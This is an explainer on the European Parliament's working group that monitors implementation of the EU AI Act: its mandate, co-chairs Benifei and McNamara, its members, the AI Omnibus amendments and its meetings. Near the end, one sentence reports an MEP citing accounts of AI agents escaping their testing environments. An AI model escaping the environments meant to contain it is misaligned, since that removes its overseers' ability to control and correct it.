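# The European Parliament's working group on the implementation and enforcement of the AI Act

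## What is the working group, and what can it do?

The Joint Working Group on the Implementation and Enforcement of the Artificial Intelligence Act (sometimes shortened to AIAWG) is a group of Members of the European Parliament (MEPs). They follow how the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the member states put the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, into practice. Parliament's Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) created the group and run it jointly. It first met on 24 October 2024. That month, a Parliament spokesperson told Euronews that the co-chairs were Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the centre-left S&D group, for IMCO, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group, for LIBE (Kroet, 2024).

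MEPs in the working group can invite officials, question them and report back to the two committees. Nothing Parliament has published gives the group a vote on legislation, a veto over the Commission or a right to see documents.

### The AI Act and who enforces it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are models that can perform many tasks. The law covers companies anywhere in the world that sell AI in the EU. It exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

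The overview in the European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned AI practices, including social scoring and the mass scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Companies may sell "high-risk" systems if the systems meet a long set of requirements. High-risk systems are either those used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, or AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I), such as medical devices. Chatbots and image generators have lighter transparency duties, and most other AI systems have none.

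Enforcement is split between the EU and its member states. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), Parliament's in-house research department. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documentation, run its own evaluations and request access to the most advanced models. Companies that do not comply face fines of up to 3% of global turnover. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

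National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale in a member state are legal, enforce the Act for most other AI systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor does the same for AI that the EU's own institutions use, as the current Supervisor told the working group in March (Wiewiórowski, 2026, *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*).

This boundary moved in the summer of 2026, when the AI Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, took effect; its official text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the new Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the very largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, would fall to the AI Office, while a recruitment tool that a small firm builds on another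 company's model would stay with the national authority. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and in the courts. A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office then has four months to announce whether it will act.

Even so, national authorities keep a large share of the work, and many countries were slow to set them up. Benifei told a meeting of national parliamentarians in April 2026 that leaving so much to the member states was risky. By March, he said, only eight had designated the market surveillance authority that will serve as their central contact point, although the obligation had applied since August 2025. He also cited the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, as a warning about uneven resources and fragmented enforcement. His remarks appear in *Le règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle*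 (Keuten, 2026), a report to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives by the member who attended on its behalf.

The Act's rules start to apply in stages. The table follows the dates as the AI Omnibus left them.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models; rules on governance; most penalties |
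| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for every member state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can test AI before selling it |
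| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would have begun in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. They were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission requested them from the European standards bodies in 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard had appeared by then. At the end of 2026, the working group's monitoring of high-risk AI is therefore mostly limited to preparation, but it can monitor enforcement of the bans and of the rules for general-purpose models.

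### The mandate

Parliament has published one sentence on the working group's purpose. According to its *Working Group* page, the coordinators of the IMCO and LIBE committees set the group up for "monitoring and scrutinizing the implementation and enforcement of the AI Act". Coordinators are the MEPs who speak for their political groups in a committee, and political groups are alliances of like-minded MEPs from different countries.

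Javier Zarzalejos, who chairs LIBE, gave a somewhat fuller account at the April 2026 meeting. According to Keuten's summary, he said the group's main task is following the implementation and enforcement of the Act, and its role is to support Parliament's own work. To do this, he said, it talks to other institutions, above all the Commission, and to outside parties such as civil society organisations and academics. He said the group includes members of IMCO and LIBE, some of whom negotiated the Act, and members of three associated committees (Legal Affairs; Industry, Research and Energy; Culture and Education). "Following" is milder than "scrutinizing", but the word comes from a Belgian report in French and Dutch, so it does not show that the group has a narrower mandate.

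A fuller written mandate does not seem to be public. The group's page on the European Parliament's website links to a list of members, a document on the first meeting, recordings of the co-chairs' reports to committee and a few press releases, but no terms of reference. The coordinators may have agreed on some internally. Without seeing them, outsiders cannot check, for example, whether the group has a fixed term or whether the Commission has promised it any information.

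### What the group cannot do

The July 2025 edition of Parliament's Rules of Procedure (European Parliament, 2025) has no heading for working groups anywhere in its 251 rules. Its chapter on committees has separate headings for standing committees, special committees, temporary legislative committees, committees of inquiry and subcommittees.

The group's standing therefore seems to rest on the coordinators' decision alone. Rule 220 governs coordinators, and in an older version of that rule (European Parliament, 2019), their meetings serve to "prepare decisions to be taken by the committee". The same coordinators could presumably change the group's task or dissolve the group without a vote of the full Parliament.

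Parliament as a whole is in a much stronger position than the working group. Article 14 of the Treaty on European Union gives it "functions of political control", which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) takes to cover the Commission's work at every stage, including after a law is passed. The AI Act defines the AI Office as part of the Commission, so this control extends to the AI Office too. MEPs have no comparable control over national market surveillance authorities.

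Parliament ordinarily exercises political control through parliamentary questions. The Rules of Procedure provide for written questions, oral questions with debate, Question Time and "major interpellations" (Rules 142 to 145). A question that an MEP asks an official at a working group meeting is none of these, so a member who wants a formal written answer from the Commission has to table a written question like any other MEP.

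Parliament's hardest power under the AI Act concerns delegated acts. These are rules that the Commission adopts on its own to supplement a law or to change its less essential parts. The AI Act allows the Commission to use them for some weighty matters, including changes to the list of high-risk uses. Article 97 sets out the checks:

- After the Commission notifies a delegated act, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object. Either can extend this by another three months. If either objects, the act does not enter into force.
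- Either institution can revoke the Commission's power at any time, although delegated acts already in force stay valid.
- The power lasts five years and renews itself unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends. For the original powers, which date from 1 August 2024, that means acting by about the start of May 2029.

The AI Omnibus kept these checks and added two new powers subject to them. The more important one lets the Commission relax particular high-risk requirements for products where other EU safety law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must adopt the first acts under this power by 2 August 2027, so Parliament may well have to decide whether to object to one before the high-risk rules for products begin to apply. The working group could study a draft and advise the committees to oppose it, but Parliament itself would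 have to make the objection.

The Commission also steers the AI Act through guidelines and codes of practice, which this veto does not cover because they are not delegated acts. The best-known example is the Code of Practice of July 2025, which providers of general-purpose AI models can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the Act. Article 97 gives Parliament no way to stop such a document, so MEPs who dislike a draft have to persuade the people writing it. An informal group is at much less of a disadvantage in that work than where Parliament has a formal veto.

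The Commission must also report to Parliament. Article 112 of the Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 112* page, requires it to assess once a year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses need changing, and to submit its findings to Parliament and the Council. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also submit a broader evaluation to them. The AI Omnibus did not amend this article. One of the yearly assessments, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, is addressed to both institutions. The working group can discuss such a report, but the Commission does not have to submit one to the group.

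The group also does not handle legislation. When the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, IMCO and LIBE dealt with it as full committees under the joint procedure of Rule 59, and the whole Parliament voted on the result on 16 June 2026. The resolution in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the committees that contributed and does not mention the working group.

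Neither the group nor Parliament has a seat on the AI Board, where the member states coordinate how they apply the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 65* page, each member state sends one representative. The European Data Protection Supervisor attends as an observer, and the AI Office attends without a vote. One of the member states chairs the Board, and the AI Office acts as its secretariat. The AI Omnibus did not change this article either. MEPs who want to know what the Board has discussed have to ask someone who attended or rely on what the Board publishes.

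### The groups it was modelled on

IMCO already had working groups for two other digital laws. The Digital Services Act sets duties for online platforms, for instance on illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act restrains the largest technology companies, or "gatekeepers", from using their position against competitors. *European Parliament Sets Up Working Group to Oversee Implementation*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy organisation, quoted a report by the news service MLex that the AI group followed these examples. MLex said their purpose was to monitor enforcement and keep up pressure on the Commission. In April 2026, IMCO's vice-chair, Christian Doleschal, also grouped the three together as bodies that help the committee follow how these laws work in practice.

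The older groups illustrate this work. In January 2026 the Digital Markets Act group examined whether Amazon's marketplace and advertising business complied with the law. A month earlier, the Digital Services Act group heard from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, about ongoing enforcement cases. The chairs then reported to the committee, according to the European Parliament's *Subject files*, IMCO's page of current business. The AI group reports the same way. As early as January 2025, Benifei and the chair of the Digital Markets Act group, Andreas Schwab, briefed IMCO at the same meeting, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament's monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources*.

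The AI group has two co-chairs because it belongs to two committees. This is no longer unusual. Since December 2025, IMCO and the International Trade committee have also shared a working group on the EU's ban on products made with forced labour.

A bigger difference is that the Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act, so MEPs who are unhappy about Amazon can complain to the one institution responsible. Under the AI Act, this works for general-purpose models but much less well for hiring tools or credit-scoring systems, where the decisions will mostly fall to authorities in 27 countries. McNamara told the April 2026 meeting that the national rollout would decide whether the Act succeeds, and that this was part of the reason for having the group. He and Benifei had invited members of national parliaments, who can question their own governments about the authorities that the European Parliament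 cannot hold to account.

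## When and how was it set up, and how were its co-chairs chosen?

IMCO and LIBE agreed in late July 2024 to form a working group, but it did not meet for another three months. The delay was partly due to the European election in June. LIBE had lost some of the MEPs who worked on the AI Act, and it did not approve the group until mid-October. The European Parliament's page on the group doesn't give a date for the coordinators' decision, so this order of events is based on news reports, some of which rely on unnamed sources.

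### Complaints about the AI Office

MEPs were questioning the Commission about the AI Office months before the Act entered into force. On 11 April 2024, Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss (2024) asked in *Selection procedure for and profile of the director* how the Commission would choose the Office's head. The three belonged to the Greens/EFA, Renew and EPP groups. They wanted an international expert with a proven record who could resist what they called "unprecedented lobbying efforts", and asked how the Commission would attract such people. They also asked whether the candidates would appear at public hearings before Parliament, which holds hearings for future commissioners but not normally for the heads of Commission departments.

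By July the argument had moved to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The Commission wanted the code to cover transparency, copyright, and how companies should assess and reduce the most serious risks from their models. Whoever wrote it would strongly influence what the law required in practice.

A group of MEPs including Benifei, who had been one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, wrote to the Commission about the drafting of the code. According to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), published on 11 July, they were worried that the Commission planned to start with only the companies that provide the models, and that these companies could then "define concrete practices on their own terms". The MEPs asked the Commission to involve civil society, academics and other businesses as well. They argued that a code shaped by the dominant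 companies alone would be short-sighted and could have less influence outside Europe.

The letter had not been published, according to *EU Digital Policy Update*, a newsletter from the public affairs consultancy Publyon. Publyon named one other signatory, Axel Voss of the EPP, who had also signed the April question. The complaint therefore had support from both the centre-left and the centre-right, but the press coverage does not show how many MEPs signed.

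The Commission soon did much of what they had asked. On 30 July it invited civil society representatives, academics and rights holders, along with the companies, to contribute to the code (European Commission, *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). ANSA (2024) described this as a turning point after the letter.

Publyon's July newsletter also mentioned a report by the news site Euractiv that the AI Office planned to give civil society organisations a consultation role. The Office may have been planning this before the MEPs sent their letter, or it may have been responding to it.

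### Agreement in July

The first reports of a working group appeared in the last week of July, between the letter and the Commission's consultation. On 26 July, Luca Bertuzzi (2024) of MLex wrote in *EU lawmakers approve working group to monitor AI law’s implementation* that Parliament would set one up. CADE, a project on civil society's role in digital policy, cited unnamed sources in *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation* and named IMCO and LIBE as the committees involved. It added that the committees would decide after the summer how the group would work.

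According to CADE, both committees were uneasy about how openly the AI Office was hiring and how much say civil society would have. Euractiv, as quoted by CAIDP, said MEPs had "previously expressed" both concerns. Neither outlet reported that the committees had created the group because of them.

A simpler explanation is that IMCO had earlier groups on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and MEPs who worked on technology had been pushing for a larger role in how the Commission carries out such laws. Parliament would probably have set up a group for the AI Act even without a letter, though the complaints gave the group something to work on from the start.

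The July decision seems to have been an agreement in principle. The committees had only just received their members for the new term and had not yet decided who would sit in the group or how it would operate. On 4 October, Kroet wrote in *European Parliament's legal committee seeks involvement in AI group* that the group still had to be formalised.

### Delay in September

One of the two committees had approved the group's composition and working method by 12 September, according to *European Parliament working group on AI moves ahead amid political games* (Bertuzzi, 2024). The other still had to decide who would replace some important MEPs after the election.

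IMCO was almost certainly the committee that had finished, because LIBE gave its approval only on 14 October. IMCO therefore gave its approval on or before 12 September 2024. The exact day does not seem to be public.

In her 4 October article, Kroet wrote that IMCO might decide the group's composition at its meeting on 14 October, a month after it had apparently done so. The Legal Affairs committee (JURI) had asked to join the group, which was originally meant only for IMCO and LIBE, and this request may have reopened the question of who would sit in it.

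After the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, Parliament's committees argued about which of them should lead on it, and IMCO and LIBE ended up sharing the work. JURI's request in 2024 raised a similar question about who would oversee the finished law. By 16 October, Euronews was reporting that the group would include JURI members, although JURI had not yet picked anyone.

LIBE's biggest loss was Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew who had led Parliament's work on the Act with Benifei but did not return to Parliament after the election. According to Kroet, Parliament's earlier monitoring groups were chaired by the MEPs who had led the work on the law in question. On that pattern, Benifei and Tudorache would have been the obvious co-chairs.

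### Choosing the co-chairs

Benifei's selection appears to have been straightforward. He was still an MEP and sat on IMCO, and the earlier groups provided a clear precedent. At an event in early October, he was already saying that the group would be running by mid-month. The press reported no rival for the post.

The LIBE post was less predictable. On 14 October, the day LIBE's coordinators approved the group, *European Parliament's civil liberty committee clears AI working group* (Bertuzzi, 2024) described Sophie Wilmès, a Renew MEP and former prime minister of Belgium, as "in pole position" to become co-chair alongside Benifei.

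Two days later, the post went to Michael McNamara. Renew chose him at an internal meeting, according to Bertuzzi (2024) in *Michael McNamara appointed co-chair of European Parliament’s AI working group*. Kroet reported in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers* that a Parliament spokesperson had confirmed both co-chairs to Euronews.

Renew does not seem to have published a reason for preferring McNamara. It is unclear whether Wilmès lost a contest, since "pole position" was a journalist's assessment and she may not have wanted the job.

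The reports show that a political group filled the post. No one reported a vote by LIBE's members on the two names. The choice kept the post with Renew, Tudorache's political group, so S&D and Renew, which had led the negotiations, now led the monitoring. The political groups may have arranged this deliberately, but no public document sets out such a rule. Renew had an interest in the subject. Publyon's summary of leaked plans for the new term lists the correct implementation of the AI Act among Renew's digital priorities.

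McNamara was first elected to the European Parliament in June 2024, for Ireland South, after the AI Act had been negotiated and adopted. He is a barrister and farmer who represented County Clare in the Irish parliament from 2011 to 2016 and from 2020 to 2024, according to *Michael McNamara*, a profile by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He chaired the Irish parliament's special committee on the response to COVID-19 in 2020 and its committee on drug use in 2024.

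The profile lists no work on AI by McNamara before he became co-chair. His experience was in running parliamentary committees, including one that examined how a government was handling an emergency. That is relevant to a group whose members mostly question officials, but at first he would have known much less than Benifei about what the negotiators had intended by particular articles. He was also a substitute member of the Industry, Research and Energy committee, another part of Parliament with an interest in AI.

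### The first meeting

The group first met on 24 October 2024 in Strasbourg, ten days after LIBE's approval. According to Bertuzzi (2024), in *European Commission to brief EU lawmakers on AI Act’s implementation progress*, the Commission was due to brief the MEPs on its progress. The group met again in Brussels on 4 December.

Because preparation took three months, the working group started too late to question the Commission before it chose the independent experts who would lead the drafting of the Code of Practice. MEPs had complained in July about who would shape the code, and the Commission named the experts in September. The group was still in time for the drafting itself, and it started just over three months before the first bans in the Act began to apply.

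The week after the first meeting, the French news outlet Electron Libre wrote that it was unclear how far Parliament meant to influence the detailed rules the Commission was preparing.

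## Who sits on it, and how are they tied to the authors of the AI Act?

Public sources name six members of the working group, including the two co-chairs. Two of the six negotiated the AI Act for Parliament, and five had a formal role in amending it in 2026.

The table below is partial because it includes only MEPs whose membership a news report, profile or article confirms. The European Parliament's page on the working group links to an official list. A rapporteur is the MEP who leads Parliament's work on a bill, and a shadow rapporteur follows the bill for another political group.

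| Member | Political group | Committee | Role in the AI Act | Role in the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brando Benifei (co-chair) | S&D | IMCO (substitute) | Co-rapporteur | Shadow rapporteur, IMCO |
| Michael McNamara (co-chair) | Renew | LIBE | None (not yet an MEP) | Co-rapporteur, LIBE |
| Arba Kokalari | EPP | IMCO | None known | Co-rapporteur, IMCO |
| Markéta Gregorová | Greens/EFA | LIBE | None known | Shadow rapporteur, LIBE |
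| Sergey Lagodinsky | Greens/EFA | JURI | Shadow rapporteur, LIBE | Rapporteur for JURI's opinion |
| Birgit Sippel | S&D | Probably LIBE | None known | None known |

Bertuzzi reported in October 2024 that Sippel and Gregorová would join the group. Sippel also calls herself a member in *Towards Ethical and Transparent Artificial Intelligence*. She doesn't name her committee there, but she writes at length about police use of biometric identification and about national security, which are LIBE subjects. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) identifies Kokalari as a member, and Lagodinsky's author profile in The Parliament Magazine, *Sergey Lagodinsky*, identifies him as one.

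The six belong to four political groups, ranging from the centre-right to the Greens. No source confirms a member from The Left or from the three groups to the right of the EPP: the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), Patriots for Europe (PfE) and Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN). These four groups may well have members too. The table includes only one MEP from the EPP, the largest group in Parliament, so the publicly known names are a poor guide to the working group's political balance.

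Sippel is the only one of the six who has written about what she wants to do as a member. She intends to check that the member states apply the Act in line with EU law. Her concerns include "post-remote" biometric identification, where police run facial recognition on footage after the event, and the Act's national security exemption, which she fears governments could use as a loophole. Both depend heavily on national governments, over which MEPs have little power.

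### The associated committees

Besides the Legal Affairs committee (JURI), the associated committees are Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) and Culture and Education (CULT). All three had a share in negotiating the Act, which probably explains their seats. A table by the law firm Taylor Wessing, Taylor Wessing's *Zuständige Parlamentsausschüsse*, divides the work as follows:

- JURI worked on the information that companies must give to users of high-risk systems (Article 13), human oversight of those systems (Article 14), transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content (Article 50) and voluntary codes of conduct (Article 95).
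- ITRE had sole charge of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) and of support for small companies and start-ups (Article 62).
- CULT took part in deciding which systems count as high-risk.

JURI's share includes the transparency duties, and the group can already monitor how these work in practice. ITRE's rules on accuracy and cybersecurity are among the postponed requirements for high-risk systems.

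JURI seems to have a single seat, because Kroet referred to "its representative" in October 2024 and Lagodinsky's profile describes him as representing the committee. No source names a member for ITRE or CULT. McNamara is a substitute on ITRE, but he co-chairs the group for LIBE.

Lagodinsky also works on who pays when an AI system causes harm, which the Act largely leaves out. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to claim compensation, then withdrew it. Lagodinsky argued against the withdrawal in an April 2025 opinion piece. Benifei shares the concern. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports his argument that fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating anyone it has harmed.

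### The negotiators

Benifei was co-rapporteur on the Act for IMCO, and Dragoș Tudorache, who has since left Parliament, was co-rapporteur for LIBE. The co-chairs therefore match the co-rapporteurs by committee and political group, although of the two co-chairs only Benifei took part in the negotiations. He is now a substitute on IMCO, as Keuten notes, so he can speak in the committee but votes only in place of an absent full member.

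Lagodinsky is the other confirmed member who negotiated the Act. On the day Parliament adopted it, Greens/EFA (2024) described him as its shadow rapporteur in LIBE. He also spoke in a JURI debate on the bill in January 2022, according to the committee's minutes (European Parliament, 2022).

Axel Voss of the EPP wrote JURI's opinion on the Act, according to the same minutes. Kroet reports that the groups on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act consisted of the rapporteurs from the committees involved, and under that model Voss would have been the obvious person for JURI's seat. In October 2024, Kroet suggested him and Alexandra Geese of the Greens as possible members. JURI's seat went to Lagodinsky instead, and neither the committee nor the political groups seem to have published a reason. Voss may have a seat through LIBE, where he later worked on the AI Omnibus.

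Two more negotiators are still in Parliament and sit on IMCO. Kim van Sparrentak negotiated the Act for the Greens, according to CPDP's conference biography *Kim van Sparrentak*. Svenja Hahn of Renew was another lead negotiator and has been a coordinator in IMCO since 2024, according to *Svenja Hahn MEP*, a profile by IPAC, an international alliance of legislators. As a coordinator, Hahn would have had a say in setting up the working group whether or not she joined it.

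The MEPs van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss also asked the Commission in April 2024 how it would choose the head of the AI Office. They would be natural members of the group, but their interest in the subject does not prove that they belong to it.

The closest thing to evidence is what Javier Zarzalejos, the chair of LIBE, told national parliamentarians in April 2026. In the French version of Keuten's report, he said the members from IMCO and LIBE include "those who had taken part in the negotiations at the time". In the Dutch version, they are "in particular" members who had taken part. Taken literally, the French wording would also include van Sparrentak and Hahn. But both versions summarise a speech, and he may have meant only that some negotiators belong to the group.

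### The AI Omnibus

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025. In January 2026 McNamara became its rapporteur for LIBE and Kokalari for IMCO, so two members of the working group led Parliament's work on amending the AI Act, which the group monitors.

Several of the original negotiators returned in supporting roles. Stieffatre's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* lists Benifei, van Sparrentak and Hahn as shadow rapporteurs in IMCO and Voss as one in LIBE. Gregorová followed the bill in LIBE for the Greens. Lagodinsky wrote JURI's opinion, which the European Parliament's *Sergey Lagodinsky* page lists among his recent activities. Together, the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs came from all eight political groups, including the four with no confirmed member in the working group.

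Parliament's leadership on the file shifted to the right between the AI Act and the Omnibus, as the EPP replaced S&D alongside Renew. Benifei, a co-rapporteur on the AI Act, became a shadow rapporteur on the Omnibus.

Duball reports in *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur* that McNamara called the AI Act "very far from perfect" but a welcome attempt to govern AI at a policy event in 2025. He said that year that he could accept some delay to the Act, but warned that a long one would deprive it of the momentum it needed to work.

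The Commission was then considering a pause in the rules for general-purpose AI models because the code of practice for them was late. McNamara was referring to that pause, not to the high-risk rules, which the Omnibus later postponed by a year or more. He did not say how long a delay would be too long. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on time.

When he became rapporteur, McNamara said amendments should make the Act easier to implement without weakening its core safeguards. He accepted that Parliament had to move quickly because the high-risk rules were due to apply that August, but said that "urgency cannot replace evidence, transparency, or accountability". His most specific aim was to consider banning AI tools that create intimate images of people without their consent. In a statement carried by the Irish news site Gript, he pointed out that the Act's list of banned practices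 did not explicitly cover these tools. The subject was in the news because Grok, the chatbot on the social platform X, had been generating such images.

According to Agence Europe, Kokalari promised to tackle obstacles to developing and using AI, especially "unnecessary bureaucracy and contradictory rules".

Both could claim a gain in the final law, which includes the ban McNamara had wanted to explore and removes overlapping requirements for machinery. The ECR had supported Parliament's position in the joint IMCO and LIBE vote, but complained in *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns* that it still did too little for Europe's competitiveness.

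Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026, with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to a European Parliament press release.

Members of the working group still disagreed after the vote. Soares reported that in an October 2026 debate on global AI rules, Kokalari accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" for wanting more regulation while European developers fell behind. Lagodinsky answered that reports of AI agents escaping their testing environments were a reason for stronger safeguards. The group evidently includes people who think the law places too many demands on companies, as well as some of the Act's authors.

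### Can the same person monitor a law and amend it?

McNamara remained co-chair while he was rapporteur, and in April 2026 he welcomed national parliamentarians on the working group's behalf. Duball mentioned the co-chairmanship as a sign of his experience with the Act, and Gript mentioned it as background. Neither quoted anyone who objected to his holding both roles, but it raises a question about how well he can do both.

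The arrangement has clear advantages for lawmaking. By January 2026 McNamara had co-chaired the group for more than a year. He told the April meeting that it had spoken to the AI Office, data protection authorities, standards bodies, companies and civil society groups. The main argument for the Omnibus was that the standards and national authorities were not ready. Having spent a year asking about this, he was better placed than most to judge whether the Commission was right.

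As a rapporteur, McNamara also gained access to the Council and the Commission. A rapporteur negotiates the text of a law with both, and they need Parliament's agreement to get it adopted. The working group can question officials, but it has no such agreement to give or withhold. If McNamara had learned through the group that a rule was unworkable, he could now try to change it as well as complain about it.

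The drawbacks are more likely to appear afterwards. As a monitor, McNamara is supposed to ask why the Commission and the member states missed their deadlines, but as a rapporteur he accepted those missed deadlines as a reason to postpone the rules for everyone. He can still criticise the institutions responsible, but if they are late again, they will have missed a timetable he helped to write. He may also find it harder to admit that the postponement was a mistake, or that one of the new provisions works badly.

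Benifei has been in a similar position from the start, because he co-chairs a group that monitors a law he negotiated. Parliament usually puts knowledge of a law ahead of distance from it when it sets up such groups. But Benifei finished negotiating the Act before he began to monitor it, while McNamara did both at once for about five months. When the AI Office's director presented the Omnibus to the working group in February, McNamara was already preparing Parliament's response. MEPs at that meeting could reasonably have wondered whether they were there to examine how the existing law was working or to help amend it.

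On the Omnibus, other MEPs limited what McNamara could do alone. Kokalari shared the lead, the shadow rapporteurs could oppose them both, and the full Parliament had the final vote. The working group has no publicly known checks of this kind on its monitoring. Benifei is the most obvious counterweight to McNamara there, but he was also a shadow rapporteur on the Omnibus. If the group wanted its work on the postponed rules led by someone who had no part in the AI Act or the Omnibus, Sippel is the only one of the six confirmed members who might qualify.

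## How does it work, and what has it done?

The working group meets about once a month to hear and question invited speakers. A co-chair then reports to the parent committee in public. In April 2026, LIBE's chair, Javier Zarzalejos, described the meetings as monthly, according to Keuten.

The European Parliament's page on the group has no recordings or minutes of its meetings. In April 2026 the page listed nine recorded reports by the co-chairs, six from January to mid-July 2025 and three from September 2025 to February 2026. If the group kept meeting every month, either the later reports each covered two or three meetings or some meetings went unreported.

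McNamara said that by April 2026 the group had heard from the AI Office, data protection authorities, standards bodies, companies, civil society groups and consumer representatives. McNamara also listed the experts drafting the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models and those drafting a code on labelling AI-generated content.

### Three meetings

The first meeting, on 24 October 2024, was a briefing by the Commission. Bertuzzi reported beforehand that the agenda covered the Code of Practice, the coming guidelines on banned uses of AI and a voluntary scheme for companies willing to comply early. The MEPs asked the AI Office for a list of everyone taking part in the code and wanted to give the code's chairs their comments once the first draft was out, according to *European Parliament to remain 'alert' in AI Act's early days* (Bertuzzi, 2024). Benifei told Bertuzzi that missteps at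 this stage might be "disastrous".

It is unclear whether the MEPs ever received the list. They did speak to the code's drafters, whom McNamara later included among the people the group had met. He reported on the first meeting to LIBE on 21 November and took questions, according to the committee's European Parliament page.

The meeting of 4 February 2026 had two panels. One dealt with Article 50 of the Act, which requires companies to make AI-generated and AI-manipulated content identifiable, including deepfakes. The AI Office had set up two groups of experts to draft a voluntary code on this, and representatives of the groups reported their progress to the MEPs. In the other panel, Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, presented the AI Omnibus.

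The discussion of the labelling code was probably the more useful of the two, because the drafters could still change the code and Parliament cannot veto it. Sioli's presentation came late by comparison. The next day, *Leading EU lawmakers push for fixed AI Act deadlines* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described a draft in which McNamara and Kokalari, as rapporteurs, proposed fixed dates for the delayed high-risk rules.

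On 4 March 2026 Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, spoke to the group, and his office published the speech. Before the first bans took effect, Wiewiórowski had written to the EU institutions asking them to look for banned AI practices, stop any they found and report back. The institutions reported none. A voluntary survey found that potentially high-risk systems were most common in employment and in the field that covers policing, borders and justice.

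Both results depend on what the institutions said about themselves, so MEPs had good reason to ask how he would check them. They could also have asked about his overlapping roles. He supervises AI in the EU institutions, must assess certain biometric systems before the institutions can use them, and remains their data protection authority. He told the group he had created a separate unit for the AI Act and was considering new internal rules on how it should work with his data protection staff. He credited some of the unit's recruitment to Parliament's help in the budget process. The published text ends with his speech, so it does not show what the MEPs asked.

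### Meetings with national parliaments

The best-documented events are two larger meetings with members of national parliaments, because some of the visitors wrote reports.

Three members of the Dutch parliament attended the first interparliamentary meeting, on 8 December 2025. Their report, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een interparlementaire uitwisseling* (2025), describes the meeting as an initiative of the European Parliament's IMCO and LIBE committees. The working group's co-chairs gave opening remarks and closed the meeting. Roberto Viola, head of the Commission's digital department, spoke about investment in AI infrastructure. Kristian Bartholin of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, presented its treaty on AI and warned about large-scale disinformation.

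The last session was closest to the group's own work. Jean Carberry, Ireland's representative on the AI Board, feared chaos on the day the high-risk rules took effect if countries did not get more time to set up their authorities, and she wanted the AI Omnibus adopted quickly. She and Katinka Worsøe, from Denmark's representation to the EU, agreed that the Omnibus made technical adjustments and did not weaken the Act.

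Several delegations worried about delay and about parts of the EU's digital rules being weakened, although some also saw a chance to simplify overlapping reporting duties. One delegation asked how Ireland and Denmark organised supervision. Ireland was designating thirteen authorities for different high-risk uses, with a central office to lend them expertise, and Denmark had a similar arrangement. Several participants thought their own countries could learn from these arrangements.

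The plan was to meet once a year, but the second exchange followed four months later, on 15 April 2026. This time the working group's co-chairs sent the invitations. The exchange was the second of two "AI days" with national parliaments. The Constitutional Affairs committee organised the first, on 14 April, according to the European Parliament's *Invitation to the Inter-parliamentary Committee Meeting*.

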